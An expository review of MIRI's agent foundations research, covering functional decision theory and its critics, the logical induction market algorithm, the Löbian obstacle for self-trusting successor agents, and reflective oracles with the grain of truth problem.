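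Even a complete list of connected programs would leave a problem in logic. Suppose 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337 instead of 7,336. It's unclear whether 6,288 + 1,049 would then be 7,338 or still 7,337, because each answer preserves some rules of arithmetic and breaks others. The same problem arises when we suppose that a deterministic program returns something other than its actual output, so a definition of logical counterfactuals would have to specify which rules to keep.

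Yudkowsky and Soares considered whether an agent could avoid the question by imagining that it used a different decision function. This doesn't help, because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function had predicted the other one. They described the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. But mathematicians don't yet know whether those conjectures are false, while an agent may already know that it will reject an option and still need a sensible account of what choosing it would have led to.

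### Objections from philosophers

Defenders of causal decision theory have long argued that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either there or not, and the agent who takes both boxes gets everything available. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not how it decides, so anyone can get rich by predictably taking one box. They called such problems "fair" and reported that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival.

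They admitted that they had no exact definition of fairness. For example, somebody could punish anyone who acts as a copy of one particular agent would. The punishment would depend only on actions, but that agent couldn't avoid it. Without a definition, their claim is hard to judge, because a defender of functional decision theory could call any unfavourable case unfair.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, published such a case in 2018. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, although his father has already decided and the man's choice cannot endanger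 his existence. A causal reasoner would remain childless and be happier. A supporter of the theory could answer that the case is unfair because the man's existence depends on how his father decided, but this again relies on the undefined term.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, published another well-known objection to functional decision theory in 2019. An agent must choose one of two boxes. The left box is free, and the right box costs $100. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would choose the right one. The agent can see the bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, so the agent would burn to death to save $100.

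The reply is that agents who would choose the left box almost never see a bomb there, while agents who choose the right box always pay. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted such reasoning in a milder case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage, but sends the demand only after predicting that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that payers always lose. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who has received the demand and knows that the prediction was wrong. It recommends paying if the error rate exceeds 0.1%.

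The disagreement is about when to evaluate a choice. An agent that could commit itself before the prediction would want to commit to refusing to pay, but once the letter or the bomb has appeared, paying clearly leaves it better off. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that a theory of rational choice should not recommend an act that its followers would pay to be unable to do. Some causal theorists, such as James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that rational people may want to bind themselves to an act in advance, yet choose differently if they haven't done so. A theorem about programs can't settle this, because both sides can agree on what each program earns.

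Yudkowsky and Soares also had a good argument against causal reasoning as a guide to action. In a problem based on an old story, Death perfectly predicts whether somebody will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. For $1, the person can buy a coin that Death cannot predict and flip it to choose a city, which gives a 50% chance of survival. A causal reasoner treats Death's location as independent of the choice of city, so at least one city always seems to offer at least a 50% chance without the coin, and the reasoner dies after declining to buy it.

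MacAskill also raised a difficulty closer to the mathematical problem, which is that it may be indeterminate which function a physical process computes. If one calculator displays a minus sign where another displays a plus, they could be computing different functions, or the same function with different symbols. Functional decision theory needs an answer, because an agent can infer from one calculator's output how the other's would change only if the two compute related functions. Yudkowsky and Soares said they took no position on what kind of things computations are. That is reasonable in an introduction, but an agent that has to build the graph needs some way to decide which function a process computes.

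### How far tractability explains the work

Early work in decision theory fits the tractability explanation well. Barasz and colleagues developed their project at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and had a finished paper by January 2014, eleven months before the agenda appeared. They produced theorems, code to check them and a list of open problems. At least three of MIRI's ten decision theory papers up to 2020, including Critch's, are about cooperation through Löb's theorem.

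The underlying game was decades old, and economists had already tried to make cooperation in it less dependent on identical code. Modal agents solved that problem elegantly. The group had invented them and had little competition in studying them, which may have made new theorems easier to prove. But some questions about modal agents were still hard, as the failure to define a best agent shows.

The results covered much less than the agenda had asked for. Barasz and colleagues emphasized that their theorems showed only that a better approach to decisions was possible, not that it was practical. The programs exchange their code perfectly and may need extremely long computations. The researchers' open problems included games with several good outcomes, reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs, and bargaining among three or more players.

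Researchers tried using proofs and graphs to answer the agenda's main question, how an agent should evaluate actions it may not take. They could often tell which answer was right in a particular example, but neither approach gave them a general definition that produced that answer.

Tractability therefore explains why researchers quickly wrote papers on games between programs, but it explains the work on functional decision theory less well. Yudkowsky and Soares set the unsolved mathematics aside and argued mainly about which theory of choice is correct, in terms familiar to philosophers. Their paper and the Damascus paper are two of the three decision theory papers that MIRI listed for 2017 to 2020. By then, work on the topic no longer depended on regularly proving new theorems.

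## Results in logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection

Unlike decision theory, logical uncertainty got a general theory. Researchers started from an impossibility result and developed the theory within two years of the agenda.

### Coherent probabilities

In 1964 Gaifman worked out when probabilities over mathematical sentences are consistent with one another. Given a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, probabilities are *coherent* if they meet three conditions:

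- A sentence that the axioms prove has probability 1.
- A sentence that the axioms refute has probability 0.
- If the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The axioms leave many sentences undecided, including the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A *complete theory* extends the axioms to settle every sentence without contradiction, and there are infinitely many such theories. Coherent probabilities amount to a probability distribution over these theories.

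No reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, Peano arithmetic proves it, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Researchers therefore looked for a program whose probabilities approach coherence as it runs, and Demski described one in 2012. But a program can approach coherence in the long run and be useless until then. It could be certain that a computation will output 0, and equally certain that it will output 1, until the computation finishes.

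The probabilities that Hutter and colleagues defined in 2013 also satisfy Gaifman's condition on claims of the form "for every number *x*, ...". The condition requires a reasoner's confidence in such a claim to approach certainty as the reasoner sees more instances of it, and in the limit all of them. Sawin and Demski showed that no computation can approximate this ideal.

Gaifman's condition requires the reasoner to become certain, for example, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. The condition requires this because Peano arithmetic can check each number separately, even though it cannot prove the general claim. There are infinitely many claims like this, and no program can approach certainty about all the true ones while its other probabilities become coherent.

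Soares and Fallenstein wrote in the agenda that two other proposals, one by Demski and one by Christiano, were not fully satisfactory. They added that nobody yet knew which properties were desirable or which were possible.

### Two halves of the problem

Garrabrant and his co-authors made progress by separating two things that a good reasoner should do. One is to respect known logical relations. For example, if a reasoner hasn't yet been able to run a computation but knows that the computation can't output both 3 and 7, the probabilities it assigns to those two outputs should add up to at most 1. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) offers an algorithm for this problem.

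The other half is learning from statistical patterns. Somebody who has seen many digits of π should eventually guess that 3 and 8 are equally common, even without a proof. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* gives an algorithm for doing this. Its Benford test concerns the first digits of a sequence of extremely large numbers. If these digits follow Benford's law, a regularity found in many collections of numbers, about 30% of them are 1s, and the probability a good reasoner assigns to a first digit being 1 should approach that figure.

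MIRI called this division probably its most important research advance of 2015. It also reported that the two algorithms "seemed to preclude each other", so nobody could simply run both. The next step was to find one algorithm that solved both halves of the problem.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is that procedure. According to MIRI, Critch described it as "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics". It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 75% on some day, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 75 cents each.

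The theory builds on an old argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the rules of probability by showing that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who breaks them. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited computation, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the argument but limited the bookmaker's computing power as well. Their definition has four parts.

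A *market* is a computable list of prices for every sentence on every day.

A *deductive process* produces a growing list of proven sentences. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

A *trader* is a rule that sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day. It can use all prices up to and including that day's, and its orders must vary continuously with them. An *efficient* trader computes its strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

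A *plausible world* on day *n* is a way of marking every sentence "true" or "false" that agrees with everything published so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may contain contradictions that nobody has discovered yet.

On any day, a trader's cash and shares have a value in each plausible world. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. The deductive process then publishes a proof that at least one of the two sentences is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least $5, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true.

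A trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these valuations,

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ) : *n* is any day, W is any world plausible on day *n* },

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here Tᵢ is what the trader bought, sold and paid on day *i*, and W gives its value in dollars. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

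### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any deductive process, some program meets this definition. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one firm and then sets prices at which the firm can't make money.

1. The algorithm lists every efficient trader. It goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit, and if the program doesn't produce a valid order in time, it counts as trading nothing that day.
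2. It gives each trader a series of budgets, $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world.
3. The firm adds up all these trades. Trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has weight 2^(−*k*−*b*). The first trader's trades with a $1 budget therefore count for a quarter, and later traders and larger budgets count for less. Only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*.
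4. The algorithm chooses prices at which the firm's trades on day *n* gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world.

These daily limits add up to less than $1, so the firm never exploits the market. Therefore no single trader does either. If one did, it would still do so with some finite budget, and the firm would get a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains. The firm's other trades could lose at most $2, the weighted sum of the budgets, so the firm would exploit the market too.

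The last step is the difficult one because the firm's orders and the prices depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues considered a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, and none of these can earn a profit. The algorithm then searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these unchanged ones.

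Traders' orders have to vary continuously with price because Brouwer's theorem requires it. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, there would be no price at which trading stops. If the trader's orders have to change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

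### Two theorems and the digits of π

One theorem concerns facts that are easy to state but hard to prove. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are.

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Let φₙ be the sentence that it does so on input *n*. Running the program would prove φₙ, but that could take vastly longer than *n* days. A logical inductor nevertheless learns to assign φₙ a high probability by day *n*. If the price of φₙ on day *n* kept falling below a level such as 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 5 cents and repeat. The trader would never have more than $1 at risk, and its total profit would grow without limit.

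The other theorem is about sequences of sentences that look random. If a fraction *p* of the sentences is true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different fraction, then the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches *p*.

To see why, let φₙ be the sentence "digit number 10^*n* of π is a 7". φₙ is quick to write down, but with known methods the time needed to compute the digit grows exponentially with *n*. Assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no quick method can predict them. A trader starts with $1 and waits for each digit before betting again. Whenever it bets, it trades *w*/10 shares, where *w* is the number of dollars it has.

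Suppose the price is stuck at 20 cents and the trader sells. If the digit isn't a 7, the trader's wealth grows by 2%. If it is a 7, the trader pays out $1 per share after receiving 20 cents, so it loses 8% of its wealth. After ten digits with a single 7 among them, its dollar has become 1.02⁹ × 0.92, or about $1.10, wherever the 7 falls. The table shows the result for three prices.

| Price of each sentence | $1 after ten digits, if the trader sells | $1 after ten digits, if the trader buys |
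|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $0.947 | $1.047 |
| 10 cents | $0.995 | $0.996 |
| 20 cents | $1.099 | $0.900 |

At 20 cents the seller doubles its money about every 73 digits and never risks more than its first dollar, so the market is exploitable. At 5 cents the buyer can exploit it. Both lose only when the price is near 10 cents, so a logical inductor must end up near that price, even without a proof of how often 7s occur in π. Once somebody computes a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1.

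These results cover both halves of the earlier problem. The market's prices also come to reflect logical relations such as mutual exclusion, because a trader could otherwise profit from inconsistent prices. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted and proved that their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it for only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and derived the other ten. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) later gave a shorter account of the same criterion and its consequences.

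Ten properties follow from two, which is good evidence that the criterion describes something real about reasoning. The rules of probability gain support in a similar way, because they follow from a single argument about betting. The result also fits the hope expressed in the agenda that stating a problem exactly would clarify what a good solution looks like.

### What the guarantees leave out

The theorems guarantee that the price will eventually stay within any given distance of the right value, but they set no limit on how many days this takes, and it can take a very long time. People have computed a little more than 10¹⁴ digits of π, so the trader in the example could settle about 14 of its bets today, but it needs 73 to double its money.

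Most of the guarantees also concern sequences of sentences rather than single sentences. No theorem ensures that a logical inductor will give a sensible answer about one particular machine on a given day, because its market prices may not yet reflect the relevant pattern.

The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences in the firm's orders. With only 100 sentences, there are 2^100 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues called the result theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. The algorithm doesn't help a reasoner decide what to think about, either. A program with an hour to choose a pressure for its diamond press should spend that hour on the press, but a logical inductor has no procedure for concentrating on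 the questions that matter to a decision.

Gaifman's condition also had to be dropped. When a logical inductor reasons from Peano arithmetic, its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1. It does learn to expect no contradiction in proofs of any length set by a computable rule, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day.

Kosoy approached the same problem differently, using computational complexity theory. Her optimal estimators are the best feasible approximations to quantities that require too much computation to calculate exactly.

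### The Löbian obstacle

Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods might verify that a drone follows its rules of engagement, but a general that runs a whole war will think of strategies that nobody checked beforehand.

They suggested starting with agents that rely on proof, since people already use formal logic where they need very high reliability. This leads to a difficulty called the *Löbian obstacle*, after Löb's theorem, which is also the theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate.

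Suppose the diamond program acts only if it can prove, from some set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Write Safe(*b*) for "action *b* is safe" and □ for "T proves that". The program might reason like this:

1. The successor takes action *b* only if it has found a proof that *b* is safe. The program can read this in the successor's code, so it can prove that if the successor does *b*, then □Safe(*b*).
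2. If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe: □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).
3. So if the successor does *b*, then *b* is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 only for actions for which it already proves Safe(*b*). The program itself would therefore have to establish that each action is safe, which it can't do for a successor smarter than it is.

A plainly dangerous action is an even more awkward case. Suppose T proves that feeding the program's own circuit boards into the press is unsafe. To conclude that the successor will never do this, the program must rule out that T also proves the action safe. If T proved both, T would be inconsistent, so the program would have to prove in T that T is consistent. Gödel showed that T can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The program therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, although it relies on the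 same reasoning whenever it acts.

### Partial answers in logic

One way out is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent using T₁ can then carry out step 2 for a successor that uses T₀. If T₂, T₃ and so on are defined in the same way, an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can build a successor that uses T₉₉, and this can continue for a hundred generations. But each generation has weaker axioms than its parent, and the last can't approve any successor of this kind.

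Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, looked for designs that avoid this decline. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors with the same design. One of the draft's methods replaces the fixed level of trust with a symbol, κ, for a whole number. Roughly, if the successor proves something about κ, the parent may conclude that it holds for κ − 1. Because the axioms leave κ's value open, parent and successor can use the same ones. But the agent also has to express its goal in terms of κ, which makes for an odd goal, such as staying safe for κ more steps.

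Fallenstein had proposed a related method, called model polymorphism, in late 2012. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Kumar, implemented it in a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) one step at a time. They added a strong assumption from set theory, that very large infinite sets exist. With it, the software can build a model of its own logic and show that whatever the logic proves is true in the model. They needed an endless series of such assumptions, each stronger than the last, for an endless chain of successors.

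MIRI described the result as an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that none can put off a task forever. This condition addresses the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent must press a button at some point but can leave the job to its successor, which it trusts to get the button pressed. Every successor can reason the same way, so the button may never be pressed even though each agent is confident that it will be.

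MIRI regarded the paper as evidence that a system can trust another that reasons the same way, as long as the two have different internal states. The paper answered part of the problem, and a computer had checked the proof. But it dealt with agents that accept only proofs, and real agents will have to act on probabilities most of the time. MIRI's researchers disagreed about what else reflection would require and whether better results were possible without a full theory of logical uncertainty.

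### Self-trust in logical inductors

Sentences about a computable market can be written in the market's own language, so a logical inductor can have beliefs about its own prices, which invites paradox. Suppose the *n*th sentence in a series is true exactly if its price on day *n* is below 80 cents. Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price approaches 80 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

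They also proved a form of trust in the inductor's later beliefs. In rough terms,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) is at least about *p*.

Suppose the inductor currently assigns a low probability to some mathematical claim. Conditional on the inductor later assigning the claim a probability above 95%, its current probability for the claim is at least about 95%. Its current probabilities therefore treat later revisions as justified.

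Step 2 of the diamond program's argument has the same form, with "later believes" in place of "proves". Full trust fails here too. One counterexample is a sentence that is true exactly if the inductor's later probability for it is below 50%. Given that this later probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, and the inductor rightly assigns it a very low probability. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to 50%, the inductor assigns it roughly 50%. The theorem holds because it uses conditions that change gradually instead of sharp ones, which is also how the market can find a price for paradoxical sentences.

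A logical inductor can also partly avoid the circuit-board problem. It can't prove its axioms are consistent, but it learns to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that nobody will find a contradiction within any computable number of steps. An agent that acts on probabilities could therefore become nearly sure that a successor won't find a proof that feeding its own boards into the press is safe.

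This does not yet justify trusting a successor with a different design, because the theorem covers only the inductor's own future prices and holds only in the long run. An agent usually has to decide at a particular time whether to hand over control, and a single bad successor could do great harm. MIRI wanted "very high confidence" in such decisions. The proof-based results have an advantage over logical induction here because they apply to every step, not just eventually.

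### Testing the agenda's dependency claims

Logical induction gave researchers a theory of logical uncertainty, which let them see how much the other problems had depended on having one. Vingean reflection benefited the most. MIRI had planned to set aside work on Vingean reflection in 2016 because it assumed it couldn't make much more progress without other tools, but logical induction proved "surprisingly useful" for a number of open tiling problems. MIRI took this as some evidence that logical uncertainty is relatively central to the theory of intelligence.

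This is better evidence that reflection depends on logical uncertainty than a statement made only afterwards would be, because MIRI made its plan before the result and the result went against it. There is less sign that work on reflection helped with logical uncertainty, which Soares and Fallenstein had also hoped for. Garrabrant and colleagues listed self-trust as a desirable property, but they didn't build their algorithm to achieve it.

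Logical induction made partial progress on naturalized induction. Researchers can add to the language symbols that the axioms leave unconstrained, and use them to represent observations. In the limit, a logical inductor predicts these observations at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor. It can also assign probabilities to claims about computations it cannot run, including its own later ones, so it avoids one of the difficulties Soares described for a predictor inside its world. But it does not define what it means for a world to contain an agent.

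Decision theory benefited least, although Soares and Fallenstein had written that counterfactuals seemed to require a theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI began applying logical inductors to decision problems in 2016, but combining them with updateless decision theory has gone badly. An updateless agent chooses its policy from fixed initial beliefs that already cover everything it might learn, and learning only selects among these possibilities. A logical inductor starts almost completely ignorant and adds structure to its beliefs over time. If the agent chooses its policy using the inductor's early beliefs, the choice rests on beliefs that are close to arbitrary. If it waits for better ones, it loses the advantages of choosing in advance, such as giving a blackmailer no reason to threaten it.

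Ordinary conditional probabilities don't fill the gap either. The probability of one sentence given another is the price of both together divided by the price of the condition. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that early on, a market might price two sentences together at 12 cents and one of them alone at 1 cent, which gives a probability of 1,200%. They capped such ratios at 100% and proved that the conditional prices still form a logical inductor if the condition stays fixed. But an agent that compares its options has to condition on actions it will almost certainly not take. The price of such a condition may be close to zero, so a tiny error in it can change the answer completely, which recreates the five-and-ten problem with prices instead of proofs.

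The results therefore support the agenda's claim much better for reflection than for decision theory. They also complicate the tractability explanation. By MIRI's own account, reflection saw no major advance between late 2012 and 2016, yet all of MIRI's papers devoted to it came before a new tool made progress easier. Logical uncertainty fits the explanation better, because most of its papers came after Garrabrant and his co-authors found a way to divide the problem.

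## Results in naturalized induction and ontology identification

The agenda had no proven theorem about world-models for embedded agents to build on. Naturalized induction gained a useful mathematical tool in 2015, but ontology identification had only a method that one researcher had tried on a toy example involving a corridor, so the two problems are best followed separately.

### Two questions without definitions

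Soares and Fallenstein stated naturalized induction as a request for a formal problem. The three things they asked for (the worlds that embed the agent, a measure of their simplicity and a way to score the agent) would fit together in roughly the same form as Solomonoff's score:

NI(A) = Σ w(M) · S(A, M), summed over every world M in E(A)

Here E(A) is the set of worlds that contain agent A, w(M) is the weight of world M, and S(A, M) is how well A does in M. Solomonoff defined all three, but all three are undefined for an embedded agent.

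Because E depends on A, scores are also harder to compare. Solomonoff's score measures all predictors on the same environments, but two embedded programs may fit into different worlds, so the one with the higher score may just have had easier worlds to learn.

In ontology identification, *ontology* means the kinds of things that a description of the world mentions, such as atoms. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to find which parts of a world model represent the things that a goal mentions, and which types of model make this possible.

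Soares offered questions more than theorems, partly because nobody had an ideal solution for an embedded agent. Solomonoff and Hutter had posed their problems by describing ideal solutions, but Soares had to state his without one. He expected the answers to be useful for judging practical programs, though almost certainly uncomputable.

### Attempts before the agenda

In the posts he began in 2013, Bensinger argued that an embedded agent's hypotheses need both a description of the physical world and a "bridge" that matches physical events to the agent's own sensations. Solomonoff's programs need no bridge because they output the sensations directly. He explained what was missing but gave no formal replacement.

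Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had tried to supply one in 2012, under the name *space-time embedded intelligence*. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes them as placing the agent inside the universe's computation to varying degrees. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite them like any others.

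This model seems to include every difficulty of being embedded. But Wyeth and Hutter doubted that it was a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Soares objected instead that Orseau and Ring described the problem faced by the agent's builders, and required them to supply a probability distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the world. That distribution is much of what naturalized induction is supposed to find.

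### Reflective oracles

A narrower problem turned out to be easier. Even with unlimited computing power, Solomonoff's predictor can't model a world that contains another predictor as powerful as itself.

Matching Pennies is a simple example. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's source code. As in the prisoner's dilemma, they can't predict each other by running each other's code. A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help either, because it doesn't work on programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

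Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device. A query consists of a program M, which may use random numbers and may itself consult the oracle, and a probability *p*. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. For programs that always finish and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

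- If M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle returns 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return either, at random.

The last rule deals with programs designed to contradict the oracle. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will return 1 with probability greater than 50%, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, M returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were less than 50%, M would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making *q* 100%. If *q* were more than 50%, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making *q* 0%. Only *q* = 50% is consistent. If the threshold in the query is 30% instead, the same argument gives *q* = 70%, and M returns 1 30% of the time.

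It is less obvious that one oracle can answer all queries consistently, since programs can query the oracle about other programs that also query it. Fallenstein and colleagues represented a possible oracle as a list giving the probability that it replies 1 to each query and the probability that each program returns 1. Given any such list, the rules determine which probabilities are acceptable for the replies and program outputs. A consistent oracle is a fixed point, meaning a list whose probabilities are among those the rules accept for it.

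For the program that contradicts the oracle, one can draw this as a graph with the assumed *q* on the horizontal axis and the required *q* on the vertical axis. The required value is 100% to the left of the midpoint and 0% to the right. At the midpoint any value is acceptable, so a vertical line joins the two parts, and the graph must cross the diagonal, where the assumed and required values are equal. If the oracle could not randomize at the threshold, the graph would lack this vertical line and the argument would fail. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several numbers at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues used a version for infinitely many.

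### Agents that use the oracle

An agent can choose between two actions with a single query. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. It writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

and asks the oracle whether E returns 1 more than half the time. The reply is 0, so the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, E returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may choose at random.

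Other agents of the same kind can be part of the world that determines these values. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each therefore plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Conversely, for every equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Players here are programs in the environment, whereas game theorists usually have to list them separately from the rest of the world.

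The construction assumes an answer to the agenda's question about decisions. Fallenstein and colleagues gave the agent a program that computes what would happen if it took each action, changing the agent's action while holding everyone else's fixed. This is causal decision theory, so two of these agents would betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma even if they were exact copies.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) applied the reflective oracle to learning in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Some of the programs that Solomonoff's predictor uses as hypotheses run forever without producing their next bit, so the predictor needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on them. In the new version, each hypothesis is a program that computes the next bit from the earlier ones and may use the reflective oracle.

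The predictor flips a coin to get a bit without waiting for a program to finish. On heads, it uses the oracle's reply for a threshold of 50%. On tails, it moves the threshold to 75% if the reply was 1 or to 25% if it was 0, then flips again, halving the step each time. If a program would return 1 with probability 70%, the replies begin 1, 0, 1, 1. The predictor uses these replies with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the first four give a 1 with total probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 69%. The later replies bring the total to 70%. The procedure finishes even if the program runs forever, because the coin eventually comes up heads.

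This predictor's hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that its predictions become perfect in any environment that a program with the oracle can compute. One such environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor learns to assign each bit a probability of 50%, and the environment then outputs a random bit. AIXI can be adapted in the same way, and when several of these agents learn that they share a world, they play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

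### The grain of truth problem

Playing an equilibrium once is easier than learning to play it against opponents who are also learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each starts by assigning positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called the "grain of truth". It is difficult to find a set of strategies that always contains the best reply to a player's beliefs about the set.

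Small sets of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies does best by using another from the set. But if the set also includes "copy the opponent's last move", the player can have reason to use a strategy outside it. In general, working out the best reply to a whole set of strategies takes more computing power than any strategy in the set uses. Several authors had also proved that certain combinations of desirable properties were impossible.

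Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the set of all programs with access to a reflective oracle. A weighted mixture of these programs is itself such a program, and the oracle can choose the best action under that mixture by making a comparison of the kind above. The best reply is therefore also in the set, even though the set contains every computable strategy.

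Leike and colleagues also showed that having a grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know which game they are in. In their example, a game of Matching Pennies, one player repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. Either could win every round, the first by playing only heads and the second by playing the opposite of the pattern. But each starts out almost certain that any change in behaviour will bring zero reward forever, so neither changes.

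*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game, if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each one's strategy is nearly the best reply approaches 1. Leike gave the proofs in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

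They also showed that a computer can approximate the oracle, which had previously only been proved to exist. Their program lists all queries and searches for replies to the first *k*, with each reply rounded to a multiple of 2^(−*k*). It checks each set of replies by running the queried programs for *k* steps. If a set is consistent, the program extends it to one more query at greater precision, and it backtracks when no extension works. The replies converge to a reflective oracle in the limit, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

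Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, wrote that the 2016 paper had concentrated on Thompson sampling and had not fully correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both the 2016 paper and this correction.

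### What the oracle leaves unsolved

Reflective oracles resolve part of the question about possible worlds, since they allow a world to contain agents as powerful as the one reasoning about it, but they don't define which worlds embed a given agent. The reflective version of AIXI still interacts with its environment only through Soares's two slits, so it can't represent his prize box either. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor pointed out that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real predictors would need some form of uncertainty about mathematical facts.

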